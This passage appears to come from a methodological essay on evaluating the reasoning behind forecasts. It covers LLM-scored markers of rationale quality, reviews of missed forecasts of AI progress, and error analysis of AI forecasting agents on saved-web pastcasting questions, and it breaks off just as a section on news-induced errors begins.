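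A draft of *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* illustrates the first habit with a question about whether North Korea would launch a medium-range missile in the summer of 2019. One forecaster wrote that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths for attention when he feels ignored. Only the other forecaster used past events as a guide to how often launches happen, noting that the last such launch had been in 2017.

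The researchers trained a program to detect comparison classes, using 100 pairs of rationales. Both rationales in a pair answered the same question, but only one used a comparison class. This kept the program from learning that a word such as "gold" was a sign of a comparison class merely because people often use past prices to forecast the gold price. On a further sample of more than 300 rationales, the program's scores correlated at 0.52 with one researcher's ratings.

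The researchers then averaged each forecaster's scores and correlated them with accuracy. Among 485 paid forecasters in a 2019 competition, the correlation was 0.18 for comparison classes and 0.20 for dialectical complexity, compared with 0.11 for elaborative complexity and 0.12 for word count. In the larger 2011–2015 tournament, the correlation was 0.32 for comparison classes and 0.28 for dialectical complexity. Some of Zong and colleagues' findings did not hold up in both datasets. For example, tentative language correlated with accuracy in the 2019 competition (0.17) but hardly at all in the 2011–2015 tournament (0.03).

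These effects are small to medium, and the program detects words such as "average", "last" and "data", so it cannot tell a good comparison class from a bad one. The researchers acknowledge that insight into an unusual leader will sometimes beat crude comparison classes that "lump together cases that do not belong together". The list of fifty ceasefires may have gone wrong in this way.

The tournament's organisers also taught forecasters to use comparison classes. It is the first item on their training checklist, CHAMPS KNOW:

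| Letter | Advice |
|---|---|
| C | Find comparison classes and calculate base rates |
| H | Hunt for information and share the evidence |
| A | Adjust the forecast as things change, and explain why |
| M | Use mathematical or statistical models |
| P | Do post-mortems on past successes and failures |
| S | Select the right questions to answer |
| K | Know the power players and how they will use their influence |
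| N | Know the norms and procedures of institutions |
| O | Consider other perspectives, to catch blind spots |
| W | Allow for wildcards, meaning rare events with large effects |

The first six items come from probability theory and research on biases, and the last four from theories of politics. The checklist includes looking for blind spots, but forecasters can't learn from it which ones they have. A forecaster could carefully follow the first item using the list of ceasefires and never think about monitors.

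In the tournament's fourth year, forecasters ticked a box if they had considered a comparison class. Their answers correlated with accuracy at 0.15, while the program's scores for the same people correlated with accuracy at 0.33. The two measures correlated with each other at only 0.29. To learn which arguments forecasters used, an analyst should therefore read the rationales rather than rely on a questionnaire.

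### Sixty markers of quality

In the largest study of this kind, Karvetski and colleagues (2026) examined sixty patterns of reasoning, which they call Explanation Quality Markers. They chose the markers from research on judgement and from the tournament's own training, and recorded in advance whether they expected each one to go with better accuracy, worse accuracy or neither.

The tournament produced 424,764 rationales, but many explained nothing. "Affirming prior forecast" appeared more than 37,000 times. The researchers kept each forecaster's first rationale on each yes-or-no question if it had at least ten words. That left 55,463 rationales on 368 questions, or about 150 per question.

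GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored every rationale on each marker, giving 0 for no evidence of the pattern, 1 for some or mixed evidence and 2 for clear evidence. It scored all sixty markers in one request, and the scoring cost about $400 in total. Ten markers were too rare to use, including breaking a problem into smaller parts and judging whether a source is reliable, both of which the researchers had expected to help.

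The researchers combined the other fifty into a single composite score by means of LASSO, a form of regression. An ordinary regression predicts accuracy by giving each marker a weight, and chooses the weights that make the squared errors as small as possible. With fifty markers, many of which overlap, some of the weights will reflect chance patterns in the data. LASSO therefore adds a penalty for large weights and minimises:

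Σ(yᵢ − β₀ − β₁xᵢ₁ − … − β₅₀xᵢ₅₀)² + λ(|β₁| + … + |β₅₀|)

Here yᵢ is the accuracy of forecast i, the x's are its marker scores and the β's are the weights. A larger λ sets more weights to exactly zero. If two markers carry nearly the same information, LASSO tends to keep one and drop the other. In this study it kept 19 of the 50 markers for predicting the accuracy of single forecasts.

A rationale's composite score is the accuracy that the regression predicts for it. To avoid testing the weights on the data used to fit them, the researchers divided the questions into five parts, fitted the weights on four and applied them to the fifth. They did this five times, holding out a different part each time.

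A composite of the markers correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts, measured against the crowd baseline. A composite built in the same way from older methods, including the 2022 study's program, automatic complexity scores and counts of word types, correlated at 0.06. For forecasters' average accuracy over a season, the correlations were 0.51 for the markers and 0.39 for the older methods.

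A correlation of 0.19 means the markers account for less than 4% of the variation in accuracy, so they are of little use for predicting how well any one forecast will turn out. No measure could predict this very well, because a single forecast's score depends so much on luck. Averaging over many forecasts removes much of this luck, which is one reason the correlations for forecasters are higher.

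### Which markers went with accuracy

The table shows some of the larger weights. Each weight is the change in accuracy associated with a rise of one standard deviation in a marker's score, holding the other markers constant. Accuracy is measured in Brier points relative to the crowd for single forecasts, and in standard deviations from the average score on a question for forecasters.

| Marker | What the model looked for | Weight, single forecasts | Weight, forecasters |
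|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast and Rationale Align | The probability fits what the text says | +0.023 | +0.046 |
| Timing | Takes account of the time left | +0.001 | +0.032 |
| Teaming Agree | Agrees with a teammate's point | +0.003 | +0.025 |
| Inevitable or Impossible | Calls the outcome inevitable or impossible | +0.011 | +0.014 |
| Extreme Confidence | Says the event will or won't happen, or is nearly certain | −0.019 | 0 |
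| Confirmation Bias | Gives evidence only for a favoured outcome | −0.010 | −0.017 |
| Simplification Bias | Reduces a complex question to a simple view | −0.005 | −0.036 |
| Inside View | Ignores past events and precedent | 0 | −0.027 |

Individually, concrete reasoning and verifiable facts were also associated with higher accuracy, and gut feeling and vague generalities with lower accuracy. Among markers clearly correlated with accuracy, the researchers correctly predicted the direction for 21 of 23 when analyzing single forecasts and 34 of 36 when analyzing forecasters. One surprise was that people who complained that a situation was too complex to forecast tended to be slightly more accurate than average.

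Reading the weights as a list of good and bad habits can be misleading. Statistical reasoning has a weight of only 0.001 in both columns, but this doesn't mean that base rates are useless. Comparison classes were among the best predictors in the 2022 study. Inside View is roughly the absence of a comparison class, so its negative weight probably captures much of the same information.

Two of the other markers, Extreme Confidence and Inevitable or Impossible, have almost the same description but opposite weights. A forecaster who writes that a truce "will certainly hold" could score on both, and the two weights would partly cancel out. An analyst shouldn't draw strong conclusions from either weight without looking at the rationales behind it.

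### Weak rationales stand out more than strong ones

Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by composite score. Forecasts in the lowest group were on average 0.13 Brier points worse than the crowd, and those in the third-lowest were 0.04 worse. Accuracy improved by only 0.01 within the middle three groups and 0.02 within the top three. The markers therefore separate poor rationales from the rest but do little to separate good ones from very good ones.

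Rationale scores are of limited use in combining forecasts. In one test, researchers took the first thirty forecasts on each question and combined only the ten or twenty ranked highest. Choosing the forecasts with the highest-scoring rationales did little to improve the result, especially with the median, which already ignores outliers. Choosing forecasters whose rationales usually scored well worked better, as did choosing those who had been most accurate the previous year.

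A track record is still the best guide to a person's accuracy where one exists. Accuracy in one season correlated with accuracy in the next at 0.70, while the markers correlated with accuracy at 0.55. But the markers also work for newcomers, since they require only a sample of the person's writing.

### Human raters and long rationales

In the tournament's final season, experienced forecasters rated other people's rationales from 1 to 5 for how useful they were and how well they followed CHAMPS KNOW. Karvetski and colleagues analysed 5,190 rationales with at least three ratings each. The correlation with forecast accuracy was 0.07 for the average rating and 0.23 for the markers, whose weights were fitted on earlier seasons. Across the 141 forecasters with enough rated rationales, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.50, a difference that could be due to chance.

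The raters tended to give longer rationales higher ratings, although length was almost unrelated to accuracy. The square root of a rationale's word count correlated at 0.62 with its rating and at −0.03 with its accuracy. For most markers, the raters judged correctly whether they went with higher or lower accuracy. For example, they preferred facts to generalities and disliked gut feeling. However, they gave too much credit for facts and hardly penalised extreme confidence, which had the largest negative weight for accuracy. They also disagreed with one another (average kappa 0.24).

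These results are a reason for caution when grading arguments by how convincing they sound. If the fifth ceasefire forecaster had written three paragraphs about ammunition and winter roads, raters would probably have preferred them to a single line about fifty past ceasefires, regardless of which better predicted the outcome.

### The prompt contained the probability

The comparison with human raters is not entirely fair, because the raters saw only the rationale, while GPT-4o's prompt also contained the forecast. The marker with the largest positive weight is whether the probability fits the text, which nobody can judge without knowing the probability. The Extreme Confidence marker may also partly reflect an extreme forecast, such as 99%, rather than the wording.

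This matters because a forecaster's probability can predict their score regardless of their rationale. If the crowd's forecast is correct on average, a forecaster who departs from it can expect to do worse by the square of the difference. Suppose the crowd gives a truce a 70% chance of holding, and two forecasters submit the same rationale with forecasts of 75% and 99%. They can expect to do worse than the crowd by 0.0025 and 0.084 respectively. GPT-4o did not see the crowd's forecast, but extreme probabilities will often be far from it, so a marker that responds to them would predict accuracy even if the model ignored the text.

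The older methods and the human raters had only the text, and they reached 0.06 and 0.07 respectively, which is consistent with this explanation. But the older methods were cruder and the raters had other weaknesses, so we can't tell from these results how much of the markers' advantage comes from the number.

Karvetski and colleagues tried six changes to the prompt, such as shuffling the markers and scoring them as present or absent, but all six versions still included the forecast probability. It would help to score the rationales again without that probability, leaving out the markers that depend on it. It would also help to add each forecast's distance from the crowd to the regression and see whether the markers still improve the prediction.

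### New questions from 2025

GPT-4o's training data runs to October 2023, so information about the outcomes may have influenced its scores for the old rationales. To test this, Karvetski and colleagues applied the markers to a separate experiment whose questions resolved in the summer of 2025. Its forecasters were different and gave ranges for numerical quantities instead of probabilities. The researchers adapted the descriptions of five markers but kept the weights from the old tournament.

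The correlations fell only slightly, to 0.16 for single forecasts and 0.46 for forecasters, so the model's memory of the outcomes cannot explain most of the original result. But the model still saw the numerical forecasts, so this test does not show how much they contributed.

Human ratings predicted accuracy better this time. Participants had rated how helpful each rationale was for updating their own forecasts, and these ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts, slightly higher than the markers had. The markers still correlated more strongly with forecasters' accuracy, at 0.46 compared with 0.33 for the ratings. Length was again the strongest single predictor of a high rating.

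The test covered 42,809 rationales but only 24 questions, so the difference between 0.19 and 0.16 is much less certain than it seems from the number of rationales. A different set of 24 questions might well reverse it.

### Scoring markers together or one at a time

Karvetski and colleagues had a second model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, rescore all 55,463 rationales. The two models agreed moderately well overall (kappa = 0.59), but their agreement was high for some markers, including statistical reasoning and agreement with teammates, and only slight for others. The main results hardly changed. Gemini's composite correlated with accuracy at 0.15 for single forecasts and 0.54 for forecasters.

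The scores changed far more when the model rated one marker at a time. On a random sample of 500 rationales, only 59.6% of GPT-4o's scores stayed the same. When it rated only whether the forecast was out of line with the rationale, it scored 497 of the 500 as showing clear evidence of a mismatch, but when it rated all the markers together, it scored the two as matching in nearly every case. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, was more consistent, but a quarter of its scores still changed.

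The researchers suggest that seeing related markers side by side helps a model tell them apart. Newer models may be less sensitive to which markers appear together, but the result matters for any codebook of specific arguments. If an analyst adds an entry about monitors to the ceasefire codebook, the model's scores for the other entries may change. The analyst should therefore freeze the whole list, and recode every rationale if the list changes.

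### Skill or argument

The correlation of 0.51 for forecasters does not by itself show that good arguments lead to accurate forecasts. It would also arise if skilled people wrote in a certain way, even if you could learn nothing more about a particular forecast from the reasoning written for it.

Suppose skill accounts for 5% of the variance in the accuracy of single forecasts, and a person's usual style for half the variance in marker scores. Skill and style correlate at 0.8, and everything else is independent noise. The correlation between markers and accuracy is then:

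- 0.8 × √(0.05 × 0.5) ≈ 0.13 for single forecasts
- 0.8 × √(0.51 × 0.95) ≈ 0.56 for averages over 20 questions

Averaging reduces the noise, so skill now accounts for 51% of the variance in average accuracy and style for 95% of the variance in average marker scores. These correlations are fairly close to the real ones, although the markers in this example identify only the writer.

Circumstances, like skill, can raise a forecaster's accuracy. Horowitz and colleagues compared people who narrowly qualified for a top team with people who narrowly missed out. An invitation raised accuracy the following year by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Members of good teams have more good points to agree with, which may partly explain why agreeing with a teammate has a positive weight.

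The particular rationale may matter as well. In the season-to-season tests, the accuracy of single forecasts correlated at 0.11 with the forecaster's average marker score and at 0.16 with the score of the rationale itself. The difference could come from the argument or from the probability in the prompt. A regression with an effect for each forecaster would help to separate skill from argument, but Karvetski and colleagues do not report one.

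They acknowledge that their results are correlational, though a randomly assigned training course raised the scores for the habits it taught. They add that forecasters may leave out some of their reasoning or make up a justification afterwards, and that nearly all the data concerns forecasting, mostly of geopolitical events.

### From markers to argument families

Even if the markers measured reasoning perfectly, they would not reveal a shared blind spot, because a badly chosen list of ceasefires scores as high as a well-chosen one. Both accuracy measures also compare forecasters with one another, so a mistake that everyone made would not show up in either.

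The study may still have produced useful material for grouping forecasts by argument. In the same prompt, the researchers also asked GPT-4o to explain each forecaster's reasoning in one sentence, "including specific details and not just broad reasoning patterns". With about 150 rationales per question, an analyst could group these sentences by the claim they make and compare the groups' Brier scores. One sentence will often leave out a second argument, so extracting the arguments again from the full rationales would be safer.

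Karvetski and colleagues are working on a different extension, in which language models search written judgements for recurring patterns and turn them into new markers. They originally planned to include this in the same paper and compare it with the sixty markers that people had chosen, but they moved it to a companion paper, which does not appear to have been published as of December 2026. Its usefulness for finding shared mistakes will depend on whether the models look for habits that apply to every question, which the present markers cover, or for claims about particular events.

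## Reviews of forecasts that missed

The studies of writing style looked for features of rationales that went with accuracy. A reviewer instead starts with forecasts that missed and reads their rationales to find the mistake. This can uncover errors about particular events, which a list of general habits would miss. But the reviewer usually knows the outcome and rarely reads the forecasts that did well, so a reasonable argument can look like a mistake merely because the forecast missed.

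### A survey of AI progress in 2025

In the AI Digest's 2025 survey, 421 people forecast how far AI would advance by the end of the year. Most found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter and X posts. Epoch AI reviewed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, and read the available rationales. Half the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so general scepticism about AI is unlikely to explain their underestimates of AI progress.

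| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55%, or 72% after OpenAI's o3 model | 88% | 81% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

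The reviewer guesses that the Cybench forecasts missed for two reasons. Some respondents called the test hard without extrapolating the existing trend. Others expected AI companies to avoid reporting a high score because it would suggest that a model could carry out cyberattacks.

That specific belief about reporting could be a shared blind spot. However, only a few dozen of the 345 people who answered the question explained their forecasts, and Epoch AI does not count how many used each argument or compare their forecasts with everyone else's. The belief would explain part of the miss if people who expected companies to hide their scores had forecast 50% and the others 65%, but very little of it if both groups had forecast 62%.

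The same belief came up when respondents estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high. The median estimate was 30%, and the rating rose. Epoch AI doubts that the belief explains much of this low estimate, because it should also have lowered the forecasts for OpenAI's other risk ratings. But respondents gave a 60% chance of a higher cybersecurity rating and a 65% chance of a higher model autonomy rating, and both rose. Checking whether a suspected mistake also affected forecasts on related questions is a good way to test it.

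Epoch AI's main explanation is that many respondents misjudged one of the two ways a model could qualify as high risk. A model could qualify by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat, or by giving useful help to someone with only basic training. These respondents argued that new threats would be hard to develop, which the reviewer thinks was right, but they were wrong to doubt that models would help beginners much.

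### Growth and an outdated starting point

Some of the 317 people who forecast revenue might have confused annualised revenue, which scales up the current rate of income to a full year, with the total for 2025. Only 33 of them explained their answers. Of those, nine clearly used annualised revenue, only two clearly used the yearly total, and the other 22 were too vague to tell.

Many respondents expected revenue to grow two- or threefold in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Epoch AI considers this underestimate the main reason for the miss. The survey's starting figure was also out of date, because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic together had about $6.4 billion in annualised revenue, rather than the $4.7 billion respondents saw.

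The outdated figure may have mattered almost as much as the growth rate. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's starting figure. The outcome was 1.9 times the forecast, and this ratio splits into two parts:

30.4 / 16 = (6.4 / 4.7) × (4.75 / 3.40) ≈ 1.36 × 1.40

The 1.36 comes from the starting figure and the 1.40 from growth. With the correct starting figure and the same growth rate, the median would have been about $21.8 billion. This assumes that respondents started from the number in the survey, which can be confirmed from only a few of the rationales.

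Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, acknowledge that giving everyone the same background information can make forecasts less independent. In one of their questions, respondents read that generative AI assisted 2% of American work hours. A newer version of the source put the figure between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. If respondents relied on the 2% figure, part of their shared error came from the question itself. Comparing respondents with one another would not reveal this, because they all saw the same figure.

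Respondents could also give ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Only 58% of the revenue ranges contained it, compared with about 77% of the ranges across all seven numerical questions in the survey, so the revenue miss probably does not reflect general overconfidence.

### Good arguments before a miss

Forecasts for SWE-Bench were too high, but the reviewer broadly agreed with the arguments behind them. Respondents had argued that coding suits models trained to reason step by step, that companies work hard to improve their scores on this test, and that scores tend to rise quickly once they reach the middle of the range. The reviewer was puzzled that the final score was not closer to 90%, and thought forecasters should not change their views much because of the miss. An analyst who judged the arguments only by this outcome would have counted all three as mistakes.

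On OSWorld, people with low forecasts argued that using a computer requires visual skills that language models lack. Epoch AI thinks they overstated the need for these skills, because a model can do many of the tasks without looking at the screen. But Epoch AI also says that probably few people knew this at the time. So the argument may have been wrong without being a blind spot, which would require that a better argument was available.

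Some respondents forecast scores above the theoretical maximum on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research. The survey's background material gave a maximum for each of the seven tasks, and these maximums average 1.82. An analyst could therefore have found the errors on the day the forecasts arrived, without waiting for the outcome.

The reviewer also describes their own missed forecast. In May 2025, they expected the FrontierMath score to pass 50% and thought 75% would be a reasonable forecast, because about three-quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level and o3 had just made a very large jump. The reviewer now thinks that the difficulty levels were a poor guide to what AI could solve and that they gave too much weight to one jump. This explanation may be correct, but the reviewer arrived at it after learning the outcome.

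### Trends that helped and trends that fell short

Extrapolating the trend would have improved the Cybench forecasts, but the revenue forecasts were too low even though many respondents did extrapolate. A third case is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, for which the Forecasting Research Institute convened 169 superforecasters and subject experts and rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved.

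According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, neither individual participants nor the median forecast did better than a simple program that extrapolated current trends. The choice of questions favored the program, since many concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

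"Follow the trend" is therefore too broad to be a useful argument family. A better one would specify the trend, the period it covers and why it should continue. The revenue forecasters would then belong in a family such as "AI revenue will keep growing two- or threefold a year", which an analyst could test again the following year.

A general tendency to be too cautious about new technology also cannot explain the tournament's misses, because participants underestimated AI but overestimated climate technology. On average, superforecasters gave a 9.7% chance to the results that AI went on to achieve on four measures, and subject experts gave 24.6%. One of these results was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, to which superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. For climate technology, superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32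 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

This analysis scores forecasts rather than the reasons behind them, so it shows where to look for mistaken arguments but does not identify them. It also gives little guidance on which long-term arguments to trust, because participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk.

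### Arguments written down before the outcome

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel records participants' reasons for their forecasts before the outcomes are known. Murphy and colleagues have surveyed its 339 experts since June 2025, along with superforecasters and members of the public. By November 2025 participants had written 1.7 million words of rationales. For each question, the researchers compare the rationales behind high and low forecasts and summarise the main disagreements.

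One question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Some of the disagreements were:

| Subject | People with high forecasts | People with low forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's claim to be close to solving one problem | Treated it as strong evidence | Ignored it or dismissed it as a company's promise |
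| AI's success in mathematics contests | Saw fast progress | Said that contest problems need only known techniques |
| Base rate | Mostly did not discuss it | Noted that only one of the seven problems had been solved in 25 years |
| Current language models | Thought them sufficient with special tools and human help | Thought them unable to produce the new ideas required |

The researchers published these groups in November 2025, before any of the three deadlines, so hindsight could not have influenced the grouping. Recording the specific argument also matters because DeepMind's claim concerned only one problem, the Navier–Stokes equations. If the question resolved Yes because of a different problem, forecasters who had relied on that claim would be right for the wrong reason.

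Some people with low forecasts also argued that the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, so a solution could hardly count by 2027. This argument is about how the question resolves, so a proof alone would not refute it. An analyst should keep it separate from arguments about what AI can do.

The summaries are not yet enough to score the arguments. They give the frequency of each argument in words such as "many" and "a few" rather than as a count. The researchers also sorted the rationales by whether the forecast was high or low, so when the event happens, every argument on the high side will look good, including the bad ones. Since the summaries focus on disagreements, they could easily omit a mistaken belief that both sides shared.

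Murphy and colleagues checked some factual claims before any outcome was known. One expert wrote that the top FrontierMath score had been rising by about five points every couple of months. The researchers noted that it had risen from about 1% in June 2024 to 29% in August 2025, which is four points every two months. Checking every common claim this way would find false premises before the questions resolve.

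### Grouping people by their forecasts

The panel's researchers also plan to look for "schools of thought", which they define as clusters of people who give similar forecasts across a set of questions. They will then read the rationales to learn what each school believes. Grouping forecasts into argument families starts with the reasons instead.

Grouping people by their forecasts first lets researchers follow a broad outlook across many topics, such as the expectation that AI will advance quickly, but it can put people with different reasons in the same group. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes such a case from the panel's fourth survey. Some forecasters explained high company valuations and rapid data-centre construction as a bubble, while others expected AI agents to raise revenue without a matching rise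 in staff. A market crash would count against only the second explanation.

Rationales from the panel's next survey showed a similar split about ForecastBench, a test of AI forecasting. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, superforecasters were among the most explicit in pointing out that the test's design favours AI. The test compares new systems with human forecasts from 2024 and includes many questions with plentiful data. Someone could therefore predict an early win for AI on the test while doubting that AI is better than people at judging geopolitical events.

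Murphy and colleagues also want to find short-term questions on which the schools disagree, to learn sooner which school is more accurate. Such questions would be even more useful if they separated schools by the reasons for their forecasts. For example, a question about a market crash would help distinguish forecasters who believe in a bubble from those who believe in AI agents.

Two of the panel's early forecasts soon looked too low. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. According to a reader's comment under the institute's post, the set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones.

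The other forecast was of the longest software task that an AI model could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median forecasts for the end of 2026 as 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. On May 8, before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. These results show that progress was faster than most panellists expected, but they don't show which of the panellists' arguments were wrong.

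### Bench to the Future 2

Researchers can rerun AI forecasters on the same question and examine every search they made, which is impossible with people. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, use this advantage in Bench to the Future 2, a set of 1,417 pastcasting questions from October 2025 that resolved by the end of that year. The AI agents could search only the web pages that the researchers had saved, about 10,100 for each question.

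The team, from the company FutureSearch, tested agents based on four models. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.131, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.143, GPT-5.4 at 0.151 and Grok 4.20 at 0.165. All four models' training data came from before October 2025, so it could not have included the answers.

The team also tested the models on research summaries prepared in advance. Opus's score worsened from 0.131 to 0.153, while Gemini's hardly changed, at 0.141. Much of Opus's advantage therefore seems to come from the information it finds. This matters when reviewing errors, since an agent that omits an argument may never have found the relevant fact, or may have found it and given it too little weight.

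In another test, Opus answered 200 difficult questions eight times each. The table shows how many of the eight forecasts were on the correct side of 50%.

| Correct forecasts out of eight | Questions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 89 |
| 1–3 | 36 |
| 4 | 5 |
| 5–7 | 34 |
| 8 | 36 |

Liptay and colleagues give three possible reasons for the 89 questions that every run got wrong. The saved pages may have lacked the crucial information, the question may have been too hard for the agent, or something unlikely may have happened. They cannot tell which reason applies to which question.

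The researchers picked questions on which an earlier model had scored badly or given inconsistent answers, which makes unlikely events more common than usual in their sample. Suppose an agent correctly gives a 20% chance to each of 1,000 events. About 200 will happen, and those will produce its worst scores. If a researcher selects those 200 and runs the agent on them eight more times, every run will be on the wrong side of 50%, even though the agent has made no mistake.

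The 75 questions with mixed results may be more useful for studying arguments, because the same model reached different conclusions with the same pages available. An analyst could compare the arguments in the higher and lower forecasts for each question, then pool the results. Differences in skill between forecasters could not explain any pattern in the pooled results, because one model made all the forecasts.

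### What the more accurate agent wrote about

Liptay and colleagues also built a stronger agent and describe several methods that improve accuracy, including averaging repeated forecasts, correcting for past miscalibration and looking for biases in rationales. On the 1,367 questions that all the agents completed, the stronger agent scored 0.119, compared with 0.130 for Opus and 0.125 for the average of four individual agents.

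To see how its reasoning differed, they used CHAMPS KNOW, the training checklist from the 2011–2015 tournament. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked the checklist's ten items by how prominent they were in each rationale. The table shows how often some of the items ranked in the top three.

| Item | Stronger agent | Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking back at past forecasts or imagining why this one might fail | 37.8% | 9.5% | 4.3% | 6.8% |
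| Other perspectives | 20.3% | 5.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Wildcards | 2.9% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Comparison classes | 38.9% | 34.1% | 36.5% | 24.4% |
| Hunting for information | 38.0% | 94.3% | 84.4% | 97.4% |

Liptay and colleagues conclude that better forecasters pay more attention to uncertainty and to what they may have missed. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table, because each rationale is counted for exactly three items, so when one item becomes less common, others must become more common. Hunting for information was 56 points less common in the stronger agent's top three than in Opus's, so the other items had to gain a total of 56 points. The first three rows of the table account for 46 of those points.

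The researchers left hunting for information out of their main comparison because human experts thought it unrealistic. But they removed it after the ranking, which left the other items' positions unchanged. Ranking the remaining items again would have been better.

They also gave the stronger agent's rationales a fixed structure, which they acknowledge probably influenced the rankings. An agent told to write about how its forecast might fail will do so whether or not it improves the forecast. Among the three ordinary agents, GPT-5.4 discussed possible failure more than Gemini but was less accurate. A better test would compare forecasts made with and without that instruction, keeping everything else the same.

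### The 130 worst forecasts

Expert human forecasters then reviewed 130 of Opus's forecasts, roughly the worst 5% by Brier score and the worst 5% compared with the stronger agent. They looked for mistakes a human expert would be unlikely to make. The researchers ran the agent again and kept only errors that appeared both times.

The reviewers found significant errors in 24 of the 130 forecasts (18%) and considered most of the forecasts to be of high quality, despite their bad scores. By their judgement, about four in five of the bad scores did not come from a bad argument.

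The errors fell mainly into five types:

- The agent showed that an extreme outcome was unlikely, then gave too low a probability to a milder one.
- It followed a base rate too closely after the process behind it had changed.
- It reached a very good forecast, then retreated to a more cautious one.
- It misjudged whether political or business leaders would do what they had said.
- It misunderstood those leaders' main incentives.

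Liptay and colleagues do not report how many of the 24 forecasts had each type of error. The types can also overlap, as their two case studies show.

One question was whether Nigeria's university lecturers' union would begin a national strike lasting at least seven days between October 15 and the end of 2025. The union had started a two-week warning strike on October 13, too early to count. Opus gave a 72% chance that another would follow, and 75% on a second run. It relied heavily on the union's announced plan to escalate and on its president's statement that the next strike would be "total" with "no going back".

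At the same press conference, the president had said that the union would meet later to decide. The agent paraphrased this remark in its reasoning trace but left it out of its final analysis. A reviewer who saw only the final rationale could not have known whether the agent had missed the remark or ignored it.

The stronger agent gave 30%. It cited progress on five of the union's seven demands, the union's habit of giving the government a few weeks after suspending a warning strike, and the closure of universities for Christmas. The union suspended the strike on October 22, and no qualifying strike followed. In December, the union signed an agreement with the government that included a 40% pay rise.

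The reviewers concluded that Opus had mistaken a bargaining position for a commitment. But its rationale also included the argument that warning strikes had usually led to indefinite ones in recent years, so another reviewer could reasonably attribute the error to excessive trust in a base rate. Coders should record both arguments and score each on other strikes as well.

The other case was a Brazilian recycling bill that had repeatedly reached the lower house's agenda without a vote. Opus gave a 30% chance that the house would pass it by the end of the year. The stronger agent gave 70%, because Brazil was about to host a UN climate summit and the government would want an achievement to present there. The house passed the bill 12 days before the summit. In its first run, Opus made 17 searches about the bill, none of which mentioned the summit or the climate. In its second run, Opus found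 the connection but still gave only 35%, so better research alone would not have fixed the forecast.

### A check on hindsight

A reviewer who knows that there was no strike can easily find signs that pointed that way. The stronger agent, however, noticed the union's grace period in the same saved pages and gave it weight without having seen the outcome. Its rationale is therefore good evidence that a better argument was available at the time.

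However, the researchers used the outcomes to choose which forecasts to review. Suppose a strike has a true probability of about 50%, and two equally good agents forecast 72% and 30%. If there is no strike, their Brier scores are 0.52 and 0.09. If there is one, their scores are 0.08 and 0.49. A list of such forecasts where the first agent did worst relative to the second will contain only strikes that did not happen, and in every case the second agent will have given better-sounding reasons for the right answer.

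Luck can explain many of the individual cases, but not the whole difference between the stronger agent and Opus, because the stronger agent really was more accurate on average. The researchers acknowledge that they may have fitted the agent too closely to this set of questions. A fairer review would also include forecasts on which Opus did much better than the stronger agent, and would hide the outcomes from the reviewers. If reviewers found similar errors as often in those forecasts as in the ones where Opus did much worse, the errors would not explain the bad scores.

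Opus's accurate forecasts also need review. Liptay and colleagues note that they did not look for cases where the agent was right for the wrong reason. The agent may often treat leaders' promises as commitments and be right, because many leaders keep their word. Without knowing how often the same argument led to accurate forecasts, an analyst cannot tell whether it makes forecasts worse.

All 130 forecasts came from one model, Opus. Finding the same error in two runs shows that Opus makes it repeatedly, but not that other forecasters do. The team already has forecasts of the same questions from other models and could next look for the 24 errors in those models' rationales.

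### The same models with and without news

Giving a model extra information and comparing its new forecast with the old one avoids some of these problems. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) put 150 questions from early and mid-2025 to GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all now well behind the best systems. Each model answered first without news and then with up to ten news extracts per question.

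They describe three ways in which news turned a right answer into a wrong one:

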